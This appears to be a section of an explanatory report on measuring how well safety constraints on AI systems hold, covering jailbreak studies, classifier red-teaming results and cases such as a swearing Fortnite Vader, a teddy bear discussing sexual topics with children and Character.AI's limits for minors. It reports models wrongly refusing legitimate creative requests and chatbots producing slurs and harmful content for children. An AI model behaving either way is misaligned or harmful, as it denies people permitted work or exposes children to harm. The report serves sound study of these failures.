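Timm and colleagues compared random and skilled testing of models available in July 2026. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a toolkit of known methods, and an experienced tester designed another 500 from the same toolkit. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the tester's attacks were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. None of the 1,500 attacks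 was a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at random was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists, and warns that this is "not a certificate of safety". The toolkit has over 100 million valid combinations, and finding no successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a success rate of 0.3%, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses.

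The judge's errors weaken the result further. If its misses fell evenly across requests, an attack that always worked would score only about 76% on average, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of real failures, the same attack would score 67% and probably not count as a success. Such errors are far too small to explain the differences between the models, but they make the zeros weaker evidence that the constraint holds.

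### Recent tests of deployed safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper, compares safety training and classifiers as defenses against a sample of attack prompts. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model without safety training, and 14% succeeded against one with it. A classifier that checked requests reduced this to 2%, and another that checked replies reduced it to 0.5%.

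Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four later versions of Anthropic's system. They paid people to look for ways to get answers to eight dangerous questions about weapons. A break counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk breaks found | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
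|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of requests and replies | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the request and reply together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious exchanges | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| A check of the model's activations, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

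The last system uses by far the least compute because it reuses activations that the model has already computed and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but one break is too few to confirm that. Even if the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with anything from 0.1 to 28 breaks per million attempts, which includes the rates of the other three systems (at most 19 per million). The tests also used different protected models, and some used different questions and rewards.

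The third system's result depended heavily on who tested it. None of the paid testers found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025) writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had broken every system it tested. Finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. UKTN (2025), reporting on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes this increase as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Davies found that more capable models weren't reliably harder to break and credits the gains to developers' investment in safeguards.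 Five hours of an expert's time and 1,736 hours by paid testers aren't comparable, so a report needs to describe the testers' skill and tools as well as their hours.

A test result also applies only to the configuration tested. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes versions of one model with different safeguards. With the classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading safety screening in biology. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

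### Wrongful refusals

A classifier that blocks anything that isn't clearly safe catches more attacks, but also wrongly refuses more legitimate requests. Anthropic calls the harmless requests blocked this way part of a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 has. It also reports no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest severity level.

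*Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 leading systems in which safety scores correlated at 0.89 with rates of excessive refusal. Ranking models by safety scores alone may therefore mostly rank them by caution. Some tests also reward wrongful refusals. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found an answer key that ranked a refusal above a helpful reply when a user wanted a legal notice about a shared fence.

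A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for fiction. The 0.05% refusal rate in Cunningham and colleagues' test is one request in 2,000. If one request in 1,000 came from a thriller writer working on a poisoning plot, and the system refused half of those requests, these refusals would account for the entire 0.05%. Testing a separate set of creative requests would reveal this. The set should include dark but legitimate requests, such as a villain's threat or a wolf that eats a grandmother, and writers and editors should decide beforehand which requests the system should answer.

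Some refusals might be useful to writers. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) asked 22 creative writers for their reactions to a system that refused innocuous requests in order to encourage them to think about how much they rely on AI. A test should count such deliberate refusals separately from false alarms.

### A joint report

A report on a constrained creative system should state how often the system fails under attack, how often it refuses legitimate creative requests, and how diverse, novel and good its output is on ordinary requests. Leaving out any of these measures lets a useless system score well. For example, a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score if the report covered only attacks.

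The following figures are invented. They compare three versions of the children's story generator:

| Invented system | Attackers who got a gory story within two hours | Legitimate requests refused | Distinct stories in 20 attempts (Vendi score) | Average distance from the nearest approved book | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same approved story about a heron | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
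| Refuses any request that mentions danger | 2% | 38% | 9 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Refuses only requests for gore | 6% | 4% | 13 | 0.4 | 8 |

On the first measure alone, the system with one story looks perfect. It also never refuses a request, because it answers even a request for a pirate story with its one story, about the heron. Its quality score is low because raters judge whether each story suits the request, and the other two measures show that it produces nothing varied or new.

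The table doesn't determine which of the other two is better. A publisher might accept a 6% failure rate if the worst outcome is an unpleasant story that an adult worked for two hours to get, but not if a child could get one by accident. For instructions that could help someone make a weapon, 2% would be far too high. Combining the five measures into one score would hide this choice.

All the measures have to come from the same model version, system prompt, temperature, decoder and classifiers. Otherwise, a developer could report the safety of a cautious setting and the variety of a permissive one. Developers should calculate diversity only among acceptable stories and report refusals separately. They should also state the uncertainty. For example, eight wrongful refusals in 200 requests are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 8%.

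No published study appears to report all five measures for one configuration, but several cover parts of this standard. Cunningham and colleagues come closest on safety because they report failures against people who adapt their attacks, refusals on ordinary traffic and computing overhead, but they don't test creative requests separately or measure variety. Lu and colleagues measured harmful answers and general ability with activation capping, but not diversity. The supervised fine-tuning study that reported both attack success rates and diversity comes closest to covering both halves of the standard. The sections on model safety, robustness and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include separate tests with fixed prompts and with multi-turn conversations, but none of their headings concerns variety or originality.

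Anthropic's classifiers would be a good first candidate for a joint report. A classifier outside the model doesn't change the relative odds of the replies it allows, so it should reduce variety less than training that changes the model. Testing this would only require generating stories from the same prompts with the classifiers on and off.

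## Case reports from deployed products

Once a product is on sale, the public tests it too, with no agreed threat model and no count of the attempts. The results appear in case reports such as players' recordings, consumer-group tests, court filings and company statements. One recording of a forbidden output proves that a constraint can fail, and the company's reaction shows what the company will give up to repair the constraint. But people share failures and not ordinary conversations, so case reports rarely show how often a constraint fails. They rarely identify the cause either, because companies seldom publish their prompts and filters.

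### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. The character replied to voice and text chat from nearby players, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*. It spoke in a synthetic version of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* names Google's Gemini and the voice company ElevenLabs as Epic's partners. Jones's family mentioned "fans of all ages" in a statement published by The Walt Disney Company, which owns Star Wars, so the character had to be a villain that children could talk to.

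Players got Vader to swear the same day. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes one clip in which a player cursed at Vader and Vader cursed back. In another, Vader appeared to say an anti-gay slur. Epic said it had changed the live game within 30 minutes of the swearing and that this shouldn't happen again. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that Epic also fixed an offensive reply to a player's prompt about "carcinogens".

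Epic didn't say in its replies to players what it changed. A list of banned words would explain how Epic fixed the problem so quickly, but it wouldn't stop insults made of ordinary words. The fix probably reduced creative range very little. Vader threatens people in the films without swearing at them, so the swearing was out of character as well as forbidden.

The clips can't show how common the failures were. Suppose Vader swore ten times before the first fix. That would be one reply in a thousand if it had given ten thousand replies by then, or one in a million if it had given ten million. Players would have shared much the same clips in both cases.

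### A talking teddy bear

Kumma is a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to hold conversations, according to Moneywise. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma, a stuffed rocket and two robots on behalf of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. The four toys were aimed at children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

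The toys had two layers of soft constraint, the language model's own safety training and restrictions that some toy companies added to make the conversation more suitable for children. FlowingData (2025) quotes the group's finding that the added restrictions varied in effectiveness and sometimes broke down entirely. Combs (2025) reports that Kumma had very few of these restrictions. The toy gave detailed instructions for lighting a match, and discussed sexual topics in conversations longer than ten minutes.

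One toy also introduced sexual ideas that the testers hadn't mentioned. A publisher would want a story generator to add new ideas, but here that ability made the failure worse. The length of the conversations is consistent with the persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured, but a longer conversation also gives a toy more chances to fail. The testers talked to finished products, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

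OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear and carried out an internal safety audit. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that Kumma was back on sale the next month and no longer explained matches or sexual kinks in the consumer group's new tests.

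The new tests are good evidence that FoloToy fixed the publicized failures, but weaker evidence that the limit now holds in general, because the company had the most reason to check those topics. The reported results also don't cover the bear's ordinary conversation, so they can't show whether the fix made the bear duller.

### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that anyone can create one. The service was meant to offer a huge range of characters and still keep minors away from sexual and dangerous content. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after forming relationships with the service's chatbots, sued the company. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company announced new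 restrictions the same day. It went on tightening them for a year:

| Date | Change for users under 18 | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Measures to block sexual dialogue | Chat freely about other subjects |
| 2024 | A separate, safer version of the chat | Chat freely in that version |
| 29 October 2025 | A limit of two hours of chat a day, due to shrink | Chat freely until the time ran out |
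| 25 November 2025 | No open-ended chat | Read old chats and use guided formats |

Tests before the ban suggest why the company gave up on filtering. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* found that the restrictions for teenagers were easy to get around. Researchers from the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025) spent 50 hours talking to 50 of the service's chatbots through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes on average.

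That figure is at least an hourly rate, but the hours were spent by adults looking for harm, and a single conversation can add dozens of interactions to the total. It therefore describes what a tester can find. A typical teenager could have a much better experience, though one who returns to the same character every night could have a worse one.

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That makes fewer than two million users who said they were minors, plus an unknown number of minors who gave a false age. Multiplying that total by the testers' rate would be meaningless, because the testers weren't a sample of the users. The company could have estimated the real rate by having people judge a random sample of minors' conversations.

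The ban depends on identifying minors. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) describes a model that estimates a user's age from their interactions and other data. Such a model can mistakenly let a 15-year-old keep chatting or shut out an adult who writes like one. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about the age checks, although child safety advocates praised the ban.

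#### From open chat to guided stories

Character.AI offered minors a format called Stories in place of chat. The user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025). Stories mainly limits what the user can tell the model, whereas most of the techniques in the earlier sections limit what the model can write. A teenager who can only choose from a menu can't persuade a character to break its rules, which prevents most of the attacks that testers use against chatbots.

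This is also the largest loss of creative range in any of these cases. A story with ten decisions and three options for each has 59,049 possible routes, but a reader who wants the knight to open a bakery can choose that only if the menu offers it. In open chat, users did much of the inventing. The company let adults keep that freedom, dividing its users by age instead of finding one limit that suited everyone.

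#### Bankruptcy and sale

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company's filings suggest causes other than the restrictions. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal costs contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The declared minors were also a small share of the users, though they may have used the service more than most.

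*An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's bankruptcy announcement, warned that the company would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. Users would then have lost the characters they had made. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has since won the auction with a bid of over $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. Existing adult users would keep their characters and chat histories, but accounts of users under 18 would not move to the new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

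Disney would pay $20 million in the same process, partly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the service stop using its copyrighted characters. Copyright therefore also limits this kind of product, and a service may have to remove characters that are safe.

### Google's image generator

The chatbots failed by producing things their makers wanted to keep out. In early 2024, the image generator in Google's Gemini failed because of a measure meant to add variety. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and it did so even where that made no sense, most notoriously in pictures of Nazis. The Verge attributed those pictures to a filter setting.

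The pictures were more diverse than accurate ones would have been, which made them worse. In response, Google stopped the tool from generating any people while it worked on a fix, so users could no longer generate even the portraits and crowd scenes that had been fine.

Google and Character.AI both withdrew broad features, whereas Epic fixed Vader in half an hour, possibly because Epic could list the words it wanted to remove. Google and Character.AI could not easily write down a rule, because context determines whether a range of people suits a picture or a conversation suits a 14-year-old. Three cases can only suggest this pattern, and the companies also faced very different legal and public pressure.

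### OpenAI's turn from style rules to values

Companies that can't write such rules down can try to give a model the judgement to do without them. OpenAI moved in this direction on 29 October 2026 with a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The document now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

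OpenAI's update to its Model Spec removed much of the detailed style guidance. An earlier version had sections on a warm conversational manner and on formatting, as OpenAI described at its release. The firm safety boundaries remain. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets these boundaries, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

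"Firm" here means that users and developers are not allowed to override a boundary. The boundaries are still soft constraints, because OpenAI imposes them through training.

Fewer style rules could make a model's writing more varied, since a preference that applies to every answer pushes all of them the same way. But deleting a rule from the Spec doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that learned a uniform style in post-training will keep it until further training changes it. Deleting rules also wouldn't remove the narrow data and familiar tastes that may cause mode collapse, because those were never rules in the Spec.

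In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the guidance and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. On this reading, the new values are still rules of action, and the absolute prohibitions are unchanged. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI deleted a section telling the model to be curious, which the company had counted as style. For creative work this is the more worrying change, because curiosity affects which ideas a model explores as well as how it words them.

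The new Spec shows what OpenAI wants, but not whether judgement works better than rules. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and is testing new ways to teach the values. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Difficult cases come up constantly in a children's story generator, because a wolf has to be frightening enough to matter but not so frightening that a six-year-old can't sleep.
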